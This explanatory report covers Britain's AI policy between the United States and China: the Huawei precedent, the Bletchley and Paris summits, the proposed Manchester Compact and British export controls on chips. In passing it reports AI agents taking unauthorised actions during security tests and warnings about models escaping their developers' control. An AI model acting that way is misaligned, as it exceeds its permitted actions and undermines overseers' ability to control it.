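# The United Kingdom between the United States and China on AI

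## Britain's position between American and Chinese AI

Britain is a middle-sized AI power that depends heavily on the United States and also needs China's cooperation. American and Chinese companies make nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2023, British governments have wanted to keep access to American models, bring China into talks about the risks of frontier AI, and sell more to Chinese customers. These aims conflict whenever the US government treats AI as a contest with China.

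Most of the technology behind AI in Britain is American. Nvidia designs the chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out most of the cloud computing, and the strongest models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Britain also depends on the United States for intelligence and defence. It pools intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes group, works with it to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and draws the missiles that carry its nuclear warheads from a stock shared with the US Navy. British ministers have to consider these ties in any dispute with Washington over chips.

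Britain mostly wants trade and cooperation from China. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, told the House of Commons on 24 June 2025, in his statement on the UK government's *China audit*, that China and Hong Kong together were Britain's third-largest trading partner. China is also the second-largest source of foreign students at British universities and their second-largest research collaborator, with Chinese co-authors on 11% of British research output. Britain also wants China's consent to rules on frontier AI, because rules that bound only American firms would leave out the other country that builds it. China therefore matters to the Manchester Compact, the AI safety agreement that Britain proposes to reach while it chairs the G20 in 2027.

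Britain's own assets are scattered. Its universities train many of the researchers whom American laboratories hire. Arm, in Cambridge, designs the processor architecture used in most of the world's phones and a growing share of data-centre chips, though the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of the company. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google bought it in 2014. The state's main asset is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The commentary also reports that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in America,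 and that some data-centre projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection.

### How far apart the models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on suitable computers. The leading closed models are American and the strongest open-weight ones are mostly Chinese, so the gap roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States, at least in models that the public can use.

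Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found a longer lag, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months, on data that ran to about December 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but this is not certain because the two figures measure slightly different things.

On other measures, the two countries look even closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A small gap in scores can still mean a lag of several months, because a month or two of progress may add only a few points. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), notes that Kimi K3 ranked third, behind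 two American models, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark scores. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose.

For a British buyer, whether a model is open or closed matters as well as how well it performs. A closed American model runs on computers that its developer controls, and the developer or the US government can withdraw it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once a British firm has a copy. Chinese open-weight models are somewhat weaker than closed American ones but more dependable in this respect, though there are also questions about their security and what their makers trained into them.

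### The Huawei decision

Britain has already had to choose between using a Chinese supplier and yielding to American pressure. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, into part of the new 5G mobile networks. It kept Huawei out of the sensitive core and capped its share at 35% of the access network, which connects phones and other devices to the masts. Washington had wanted Huawei excluded entirely. Meyer (2020) wrote in *The U.K. may soon change its mind about Huawei* that Britain's refusal turned a dispute over telecoms equipment into a foreign policy crisis between allies.

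After persuasion failed, the United States imposed new sanctions in May that cut Huawei off from products built on American semiconductor technology. The sanctions were extraterritorial, meaning that the United States claimed control over goods made or sold abroad because they contained or derived from its technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain without this technology, and that British experts did not have enough confidence in any alternative to keep vouching for the equipment.

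On 14 July 2020 ministers reversed the January policy. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). Johnston (2020) reported in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* that the change would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years. The last step came in 2022, when Liz Truss's government sent binding directions to 35 network operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

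President Trump took credit for Britain's Huawei ban, and RNZ's *Trump on UK's Huawei ban* (2020) quoted him in its headline: "I did this myself". Matt Hancock, a member of Johnson's cabinet, replied that the decision rested on a technical assessment, though in remarks carried by The New World he conceded that US sanctions had played a role and that trade discussions were an important consideration. The two accounts are largely compatible. In January the same experts had judged the risk manageable but warned that further sanctions could change their minds. The July announcement cited no new misconduct by Huawei, and it was the US sanctions that had changed the technical facts. Domestic politics also contributed, since Conservative MPs had rebelled against the January policy and Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong had hardened opinion.

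American displeasure alone had not always been enough to sway Britain. In 2015 Britain joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a lender founded by China, over objections from the Obama administration, which could do little more than object. In the Huawei case, the United States controlled something the product needed. AI resembles the Huawei case more than the bank, because American export controls cover the chips on which most large models run. Export controls are legal rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can leave a country.

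The imbalance also affects everyday diplomacy. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, observed in *Can the Starmer Administration Straddle the U.S. and China Concurrently?* (2025) that British diplomats who deal with China must also consider the United States, an ally on which Britain depends far more than it does on China. When they deal with Washington, China is one of several secondary concerns.

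### China policy under three governments

The language of British policy towards China has grown warmer since 2023, but many of the security measures remain. In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published the *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), a statement of foreign and defence policy. It described China under the Communist Party as "an epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and said Britain would respond in three strands: protect, align and engage.

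"Protect" meant strengthening defences for the economy, infrastructure, supply chains and science, with a promise to put national security first wherever it clashed with other objectives. "Align" meant working with allies, on the grounds that Britain had "limited agency" to influence the Chinese leadership by itself. "Engage" covered direct contact, trade, and cooperation on global problems, with climate and health as the examples. AI was not among them, but China attended Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November of the same year.

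Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024 after promising in its manifesto to cooperate, compete and challenge in its dealings with China. By that October, when Lammy flew to Beijing, the UK government was calling its approach "consistent, strategic and pragmatic". Labour had also promised an audit of the whole relationship with China. When Lammy presented the results in June 2025, he said "we will cooperate where we can and we will challenge where we must", but his statement did not include the word "compete".

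The UK government's audit found threats ranging from espionage and cyber-attacks to the repression of Hong Kongers living abroad, and Lammy announced £600 million for the intelligence services. The audit also found that British businesses lacked guidance and senior political support in China, and that officials knew too little about the country. Lammy said far too few senior civil servants spoke Mandarin. He called for new dialogues on climate, development, global health, science and trade. AI came up once, as a field in which China had advanced.

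Most of the audit stayed secret. William Matthews, who had recently been at the think tank Chatham House, argued in *Is China friend or foe to the UK?* (2025) that Britain still needed a better plan for a world dominated by China, and that the public should be able to scrutinise it. His complaint has some merit, because Lammy's summary listed what Britain feared from China and what it hoped to gain, but outsiders could not see which ministers would put first when the two conflicted.

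Starmer then went to Beijing, the first visit by a British prime minister in eight years, as the business secretary, Peter Kyle, noted in the UK government's *Trade Secretary speech at UK-China JETCO* (2026). "It's in our interests to engage," Starmer told reporters on the flight, according to DW (2026). He brought a delegation from nearly 60 businesses and cultural organisations and met President Xi Jinping on 29 January 2026. The UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026) says both leaders committed to a "consistent, long-term, and strategic partnership". That short summary mentions unspecified "areas of concern" but not AI. The practical results included visa-free stays of up to 30 days, according to the Associated Press' *Starmer and Xi call for deeper UK-China ties* (2026), which also observed that neither man spoke publicly of Trump, although his challenge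 to the post-Cold War order was plainly on their minds.

Yvette Cooper, who had succeeded Lammy as foreign secretary, listed AI among the fields for cooperation when she visited Beijing on 2 June, according to the Chinese account of the meeting, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *Han Zheng Meets with UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026).

Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and made Ed Miliband foreign secretary. Miliband met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Manila on 23 July. The promise of continuity usually associated with that meeting comes from Wang's remarks in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *Wang Yi Meets with British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband* (2026), where he welcomed a British statement that policy towards China would stay continuous and stable. Miliband himself was reported as saying that the new government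 would "continue to build" the partnership. Wang also asked for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for Chinese companies, the same phrase China's ambassador used in 2020 when protesting against the Huawei ban.

Burnham spoke to Xi on 8 September, and the two governments published different accounts of the call. In *Xi holds phone talks with British PM* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, Burnham offers continuity and wants to restore relations to their "historic high". The UK government's *PM call with President Xi of China* (2026) contains neither phrase. In it, Burnham affirms a "long-term and consistent comprehensive strategic partnership" and raises domestic security, Russia's war in Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights. Continuity seems a fair description of both accounts, since Starmer had also combined partnership with complaints. Burnham had spoken to Trump the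 day before (UK government, *PM call with President Trump of the United States*, 2026).

On 24 November Wang told Miliband by telephone that China supported Britain's G20 presidency. The assurance is useful to the British government, which hopes to reach an AI agreement at the G20. The Chinese account of the call, Xinhua's *China to promote mature, steady and sustainable development of ties with Britain* (2026), mentions climate change but not AI.

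### Three outlooks

British arguments about AI, the United States and China tend to start from one of three outlooks, though many people hold parts of more than one.

Some want Britain to stay close to Washington. They think American technology and intelligence are worth more than anything China can offer, and that Britain should make itself a more useful ally. Vidya Ramesh, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for a version of this view at a December 2025 meeting described in the British Foreign Policy Group's *Expert roundtable*. She wanted Britain to use the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum signed with the United States that September, to integrate the two countries more deeply on national security, in ways that benefit both.

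Others would engage China selectively. They would talk with it about AI risks, trade in ordinary goods, keep some research links, and restrict anything with a military use. Some of them also see a diplomatic role for Britain. Tiffany Perry, a colleague of Ramesh's, told the British Foreign Policy Group meeting how Britain might help to defuse an AI crisis between the United States and China. Wong thought Starmer had partly succeeded in presenting Britain as able to deal with both countries, and cited the trade talks that American and Chinese negotiators held in London in June 2025.

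A third group wants to reduce Britain's dependence on both powers. It usually calls its goal sovereign AI, meaning computing power, models or skills that a country can go on using without the consent of another state or a foreign firm. Writers differ on how much Britain needs. Some say it needs British data centres and a British model. Cavanaugh and Singer argue more modestly that home-grown chip companies such as Fractile and OLIX would give Britain something to trade for access to American and Chinese technology.

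## Talking to China about AI risks, from Bletchley Park to the G20

### The invitation

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, announced on 19 September 2023 that Britain had invited China to Sunak's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November. The timing was awkward because the public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act over alleged spying for China. The researcher said he was completely innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that Cleverly defended the invitation by arguing that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it shut out one of the countries leading the field.

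Sunak had earlier said the summit was for "like-minded" countries, so reporters asked whether China now qualified. His spokesman avoided the question, calling China an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and said Britain should engage with it only where this served the British public.

Conservative objections peaked on 26 October, six days before the summit, when Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, published a letter asking him to withdraw China's invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* printed long extracts. Truss cited the decision to remove Huawei from the 5G networks as a precedent, and thought the same concerns should have kept China away from Bletchley. Oliver Dowden, who had announced that decision as digital secretary, was by then deputy prime minister and was telling reporters that he expected the Chinese to come.

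Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pressed for a tougher China policy, called the invitation to China "broadly good news", while warning that China might learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*).

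Sunak had defended the invitation in a speech that morning, before Truss's letter appeared. He said a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China had accepted, but he conceded that he could not be sure it would attend.

### The case for and against

The first argument for inviting China is that AI risks cross borders. If a Chinese model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, or escaped its developer's control, the harm could reach Britain whatever Britain's own rules were. The second is that rules agreed without China would not bind it, so companies in the countries that accepted them could object that they were holding back while a competitor went ahead.

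Other reasons had more to do with Britain's position. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that several G7 leaders would miss the summit and that China's presence would give it more weight. China had also written detailed AI regulations, so its officials had experience to discuss. The commentary acknowledged the difficulty with Washington, which had tightened chip controls on China that month and expected Britain to move closer to the American approach.

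Truss objected mainly because she doubted China's good faith. She wrote that, given China's attitude to international law, no reasonable person would expect it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. She added that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, so the two sides wanted different things from the technology. Duncan Smith said that engagement only made Britain look weak and, by implication, made China look respectable.

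### What happened at Bletchley

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley Park summit. On 1 November he shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) described two passages in Wu's speech that pointed to disagreements with Washington. Wu defended the open release of AI models and said all nations had the right to develop and use AI, an allusion to the American chip controls.

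Later that day China, the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to work together to identify and reduce the risks. The Declaration set no limits on AI models and gave nobody the power to inspect them.

The British government had planned the second day for "like-minded" countries. Sunak was to meet a small group of companies and experts while Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, led a meeting of ministers. Forrest and Devlin reported beforehand that China would not be invited to the second day. Accounts conflict on whether Chinese officials attended Donelan's meeting. But China was not among the ten countries that, with the European Union, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

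That testing agreement is awkward for Sunak's argument, because the most practical result of his summit came from a group that did not include China, and the text China did sign was vague enough for everyone to accept. But the agreement did not cover Chinese models. This mattered less in 2023, when Baidu's chatbot was clearly behind ChatGPT, than it does now that Chinese models trail American ones by months.

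Truss's prediction about bad faith has hardly been tested, because the Declaration contained so little that a government could break. China's later record is mixed. It attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not join the ministers' closing statement. It did name an expert to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that came out of Bletchley. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, China has also published a framework for managing frontier risks. China may have taken these steps for domestic reasons, but it does not seem to have come to Bletchley only for show.

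Truss's point about state control was stronger. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall that China used its advanced work on computer vision for surveillance at home, perhaps contrary to the values in international agreements it had signed. The Bletchley summit did not change this. But a government that relies on AI to control its population has its own reasons to fear losing control of the AI, so Truss's objection does not rule out talks on that danger.

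The summit gave Wu a platform, but China did not need it to present itself as a leader in AI governance. Xi had launched his own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier, at a forum in Beijing.

Henshall's article also set out a disagreement about whether narrow cooperation with China can work. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union supported despite being on very poor terms. Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that China would do the same. He said American diplomats often found that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change. He thought China might become keener on strict safety rules if export controls convinced its leaders that they could not keep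 up. That has not happened, since Chinese developers have stayed fairly close behind.

### Paris and after

By February 2025 the positions had partly reversed. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, 60 signatories, including China, backed a declaration on making AI "safe for all", but the United States and Britain did not sign, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. JD Vance, the American vice-president, used his summit speech to attack excessive regulation and also criticised China.

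The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris declaration but objected that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Starmer's spokesman denied knowing the American position. The government's reasons are plausible, because the declaration was broad and barely covered frontier risks. They are less convincing given that Britain had signed an equally general declaration at Bletchley, which the United States also signed.

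The refusal weakened Britain's claim to speak for AI safety, though the change in Washington mattered more. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, from China Focus at the University of California San Diego, traces that change through the names of institutions. By June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by December the international network of safety institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name. In the same week as the Paris summit, researchers from Tsinghua University and other leading Chinese institutions launched a national network for research on AI development and safety. Sunak had worried about rules that left out China, and his successors have had to worry at least as much about leaving out the United States.

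Contacts between London and Beijing continued separately. When Lammy flew to China in October 2024, Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, urged him to raise AI safety as one of the few openings for cooperation between the two countries. Narrow talks are attractive because they need not make anyone's models stronger. Officials could compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, or agree on whom to call after an accident. Safety and capability work still overlap somewhat, since a good test of whether a model can write malware also helps a developer measure its progress at doing so. But Britain has work of its own to discuss through AISI.

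It is hard to tell how far ministers took up the idea. The British summary of Starmer's meeting with Xi did not mention AI. According to the Chinese side, Cooper offered to work with China on AI when visiting Beijing in June 2026, but this does not establish whether officials from the two governments have held a formal AI dialogue.

### The hacking assessment

In autumn 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave ministers a reason for caution. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, it judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors wanted but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, another NCSC assessment, looks ahead to 2028.

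The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported a more specific warning, that Britain should prepare for such an attack and that China was probably the country best equipped to carry one out. The second judgement is about capability and does not predict that China will attack. The NCSC expected AI to help with a ransomware attack, in which hackers lock up a victim's systems and demand money, and criminals commit most attacks of that kind.

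Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied the same day. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026) quoted Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, who dismissed the British claims as grandstanding. He said Western countries were the ones turning advanced AI into a weapon, and that they wanted to keep attacking others while denying them a deterrent. The article cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model for offensive hacking. It also cited AISI's own finding that agents running on American models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests.

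Xiao is an industry expert, not a government spokesman, but Beijing has officially said similar things. In December 2025, when Britain imposed sanctions on two China-based companies over alleged cyber-attacks, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Britain of political manipulation. Xiao may well be right about American hacking, but that does not refute the NCSC's claim about China, since both countries could be developing the same weapons. Outsiders cannot fully check the NCSC's claim because the agency relies partly on classified intelligence.

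The assessment also shows a limit to the talks Britain has sought. China and the West may share an interest in preventing AI systems from escaping human control or reaching terrorists, but state hacking is different because the governments taking part do it themselves.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Burnham began to present Britain as a go-between in September 2026. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted to use the G20 chair to reach a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (Carter, 2026) reports that he offered the country as a possible bridge in his first speech to the United Nations. But he used the same speech to promote an AI defence partnership with Washington, which *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports alongside his call for global rules that Trump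 rejects. Chinese officials can hardly regard a military partner of the United States as neutral, though they might still find Britain useful.

The plan became more definite on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. AISI had written to him the day before to warn, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and AISI could not say whether the process might one day run without people. Burnham also told the MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

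He proposed four guardrails as the basis of the Manchester Compact, which the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) published the same day:

- People keep control of AI systems, can tell when something is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
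- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Almost any government could endorse the first of these, but the other three are harder. In the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. It is hard to imagine China admitting foreign inspectors to its leading companies, particularly from a member of the Five Eyes. American companies may resist too. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

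The fourth guardrail may be the hardest for China to accept, because Burnham spoke of concentrating powerful models in the hands of good actors. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, and Wu had defended open release at Bletchley three years earlier. Read strictly, the guardrail would rule out much of what China's AI companies now offer. The British announcement also named the company leaders Burnham had consulted or was about to consult. They came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with none from a Chinese firm.

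Washington's objections are more open. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that a White House official said in September that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. China seemed more receptive. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described it as not opposed to international oversight within the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) showed an equally plain contrast in November.

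Burnham seems to have shaped his proposal with Trump in mind. He told the MPs that "guardrails" was the president's word. Britain's first aim at the G20 is agreement on technical standards, and AISI is due to publish proposals before the leaders meet in Miami later in December. Standards do not require a new institution, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, so the Compact could avoid the narrower American objection, but it would not satisfy a president who opposes global regulation of any kind. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that Trump's advisers are divided over AI strategy, so there may be some room for persuasion.

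Britain also has disagreements at home. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government has since decided to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. This avoids an early quarrel with Washington, but Britain must ask other governments to accept standards it has not yet put into law.

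Politico examined these difficulties in a report that the Greek news site Enikos summarised on 4 December. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) describes a plan caught between American reservations and Chinese ambitions, with warnings from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis and united rich countries behind stronger financial regulation. The comparison makes the present plan look more promising than it is, because Brown was dealing with a crisis that had already hit every member and had an American president who wanted a joint response.

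The Greek headline calls the project a "coalition of the willing", and it may become one. Britain could probably gather a group of rich democracies around common standards. But without the United States, the group would lack the country where most frontier AI is made, and without China it would look much like the second day at Bletchley. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs both powers to take part.

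### When Washington and Beijing talk directly

The United States and China have meanwhile been talking to each other. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. They planned an AI dialogue for September. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to use the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement when Trump and Xi met in Washington later in September.

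The Xi-Trump summit had small but not negligible results. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, lists an "incident line" for AI emergencies, a two-month extension of the trade truce and a promise to meet again in China. She concludes that neither side meant to slow down and that the rest of the world was not part of the conversation.

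This weakens Tiffany Perry's suggestion that Britain might help to defuse an AI crisis between the two powers, which made more sense when they had no direct line for one. They also do not need Britain to bring them together. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

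But an emergency line helps only once something has gone wrong. It leaves open the subjects of Burnham's guardrails, which are how developers should test a model beforehand, what they must disclose, and who should check their work. Other countries have an interest in these questions that a private arrangement between the United States and China may ignore. The dialogue could still help Britain, because Trump would find it easier to accept a Chinese signature on the Compact if his own officials were already discussing AI safety with China.

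Britain's best opportunity is therefore probably in technical work. AISI has tested the leading American models and can draft standards in enough detail for governments to debate. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a standard written by the other, so both might find a British draft easier to sign. Even so, Britain would be drafting the text of an agreement after Washington and Beijing had settled the main terms between themselves.

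## Controls on chips and know-how going to China

British ministers use their own legal powers to stop technology from going to China, although the United States often sets the limits. British and American controls overlap but work differently, and a British company may need permission from both governments.

### How a British licence works

A company needs a licence to export anything on Britain's control lists. The lists cover weapons and "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Know-how counts as technology, so emailing a controlled chip design to Shanghai is an export. Much of the dual-use list comes from groups of supplier countries. The most important for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members, including Russia, decide by consensus which items to control.

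The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how export licences are decided. Exporters apply to the Export Control Joint Unit, which brings together staff from the business, foreign and defence ministries. Technical staff check whether the item is on a control list. The Foreign Office then considers human rights and the risk that the goods will reach the wrong user, while the Ministry of Defence considers the danger to British and allied forces. The National Cyber Security Centre advises on sensitive computer technology. The business secretary, whose department also promotes British trade, makes the final decision. Exporters can appeal against a refusal, but only four of the 91 appeals decided in 2025 succeeded.

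Exporters can need a licence even for items that are on no control list. The military end-use rule lets the government control otherwise unrestricted goods if they may be used by the armed forces of a country under an arms embargo. Britain widened the rule on 19 May 2022 and extended it to China, Hong Kong and Macao, according to the UK government's notice to exporters, *NTE 2022/17* (2022).

Under the wider rule, officials can write to an exporter and require a licence if the customer may be a Chinese military, police or intelligence body, or an organisation that does research or buys equipment for one. Ministers can refuse the licence only if the export could cause serious harm, such as a threat to British security or an act of repression. Ordinary consumer goods are exempt, and so is software generally available to the public. The software exemption would probably cover an open-weight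 model that a British laboratory had already released.

*Military end-use controls*, the UK government's guidance for exporters, lists quantum computing and equipment for designing and making chips among the items the controls most often apply to. In one example, a company sells analytical equipment to a university laboratory in an embargoed country. The laboratory wants to study new materials for non-military purposes, but the sale may still need a licence because other teams at the university do military research and could use the equipment.

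### What the figures show

Refusals rose after China came under the rule. Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025) counted 600 refusals of standard licences in 2024, against a yearly average of 304 between 2008 and 2023, and found that most were for exports to China. The total fell to 501 in 2025. The UK government's annual report gives the reasons for refusals to all destinations, and a single refusal can have several:

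| Reason for refusal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of diversion to an undesirable user or use | 321 | 486 | 437 |
| Military end-use rule | 447 | 296 | 194 |
| National security of Britain and its allies | 175 | 180 | 113 |
| Risk of repression or serious breaches of the laws of war | 22 | 39 | 35 |

Refusals under the military end-use rule more than halved in two years. Ministers may have become more lenient, or exporters may have learned which applications would fail. Officials still scrutinised exports, and when exporters asked for advice about particular customers in 2025, the Export Control Joint Unit sent 1,085 letters warning of military or weapons concerns, up from 905 the year before.

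Most trade with China that requires a licence goes ahead. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) records 622 standard licences for permanent exports to China in 2025, second only to the 637 for the United States. These figures understate the difference between the two countries, because general licences let many goods go to allies without an individual application.

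### Where Britain follows Washington

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, even to civilian buyers. This was the main American break with older controls. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed its test to cover these versions too, by measuring a chip's total processing power and its processing power per unit of area.

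On 1 April 2024, Britain introduced new export controls on quantum, cryogenic and semiconductor technologies, 3D-printing equipment and advanced materials, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2024/04* (2024). It did not copy the American limits on finished AI chips. Baker McKenzie's *UK Export Control Joint Unit announces export control amendments* says the semiconductor entries include certain electron microscopes for imaging chips. The listed items need a licence for every destination, but a general licence covers exports to the EU, the other Five Eyes countries, Japan, Norway and Switzerland, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Issues General Licence for Exports of Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies*. Exporters therefore need individual licences mostly for trade with China and other countries outside that group.

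Britain made these additions nationally because Wassenaar could not easily agree on them. Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the US Commerce Department under President Obama, pointed out that Russia had a veto in three of the four main international control groups (*Written evidence submitted by Kevin J. Wolf*, 2022). His evidence to MPs was mainly about Russia. Wassenaar is only partly deadlocked. Its members agreed routine technical updates in December 2023, which Britain adopted in the same regulations as its national additions, and 40 more changes in December 2025.

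The United States introduced controls on many of the same technologies on 5 September 2024, five months after Britain, but neither country was simply copying the other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) says the items had reached "broad technical agreement" among America's partners, several of which had already acted.

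To reward countries that adopted equivalent controls, the United States allowed the newly controlled items to be exported to them without an individual US licence. Australia, Japan and close allies in Western Europe were the first to qualify, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*. Britain was well placed to benefit because of its April controls, though eligibility varied by item.

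American officials started from a presumption of refusing these items to China, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*. British officials instead assess each application against the licensing criteria, which leaves more room for harmless sales but makes the result harder to predict.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Britain was one of 18 close partners that would have faced few restrictions. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that formal repeal was still among the Commerce Department's plans for the fiscal year ending in September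 2026. British buyers lost little, because the main restrictions never took effect. But Britain's advantage over less favoured countries, which had depended entirely on an American decision, disappeared within four months.

American extraterritorial rules, like those used against Huawei, also bind British companies. UK government approval does not remove the need for a US licence. Wolf told the MPs that no other country had significant extraterritorial controls. He thought the American controls were extremely hard to enforce on cheap, common components, but a large company selling advanced chip designs is much less likely to escape notice.

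### Arm and Alibaba

In December 2022, Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022) relayed a Financial Times report that the Chinese technology group Alibaba could not buy Arm's Neoverse V series, a set of designs for powerful data-centre chips. Arm had concluded that neither the United States nor Britain would approve the sale. It was the first known case of Arm deciding that it could not export its most advanced designs to China.

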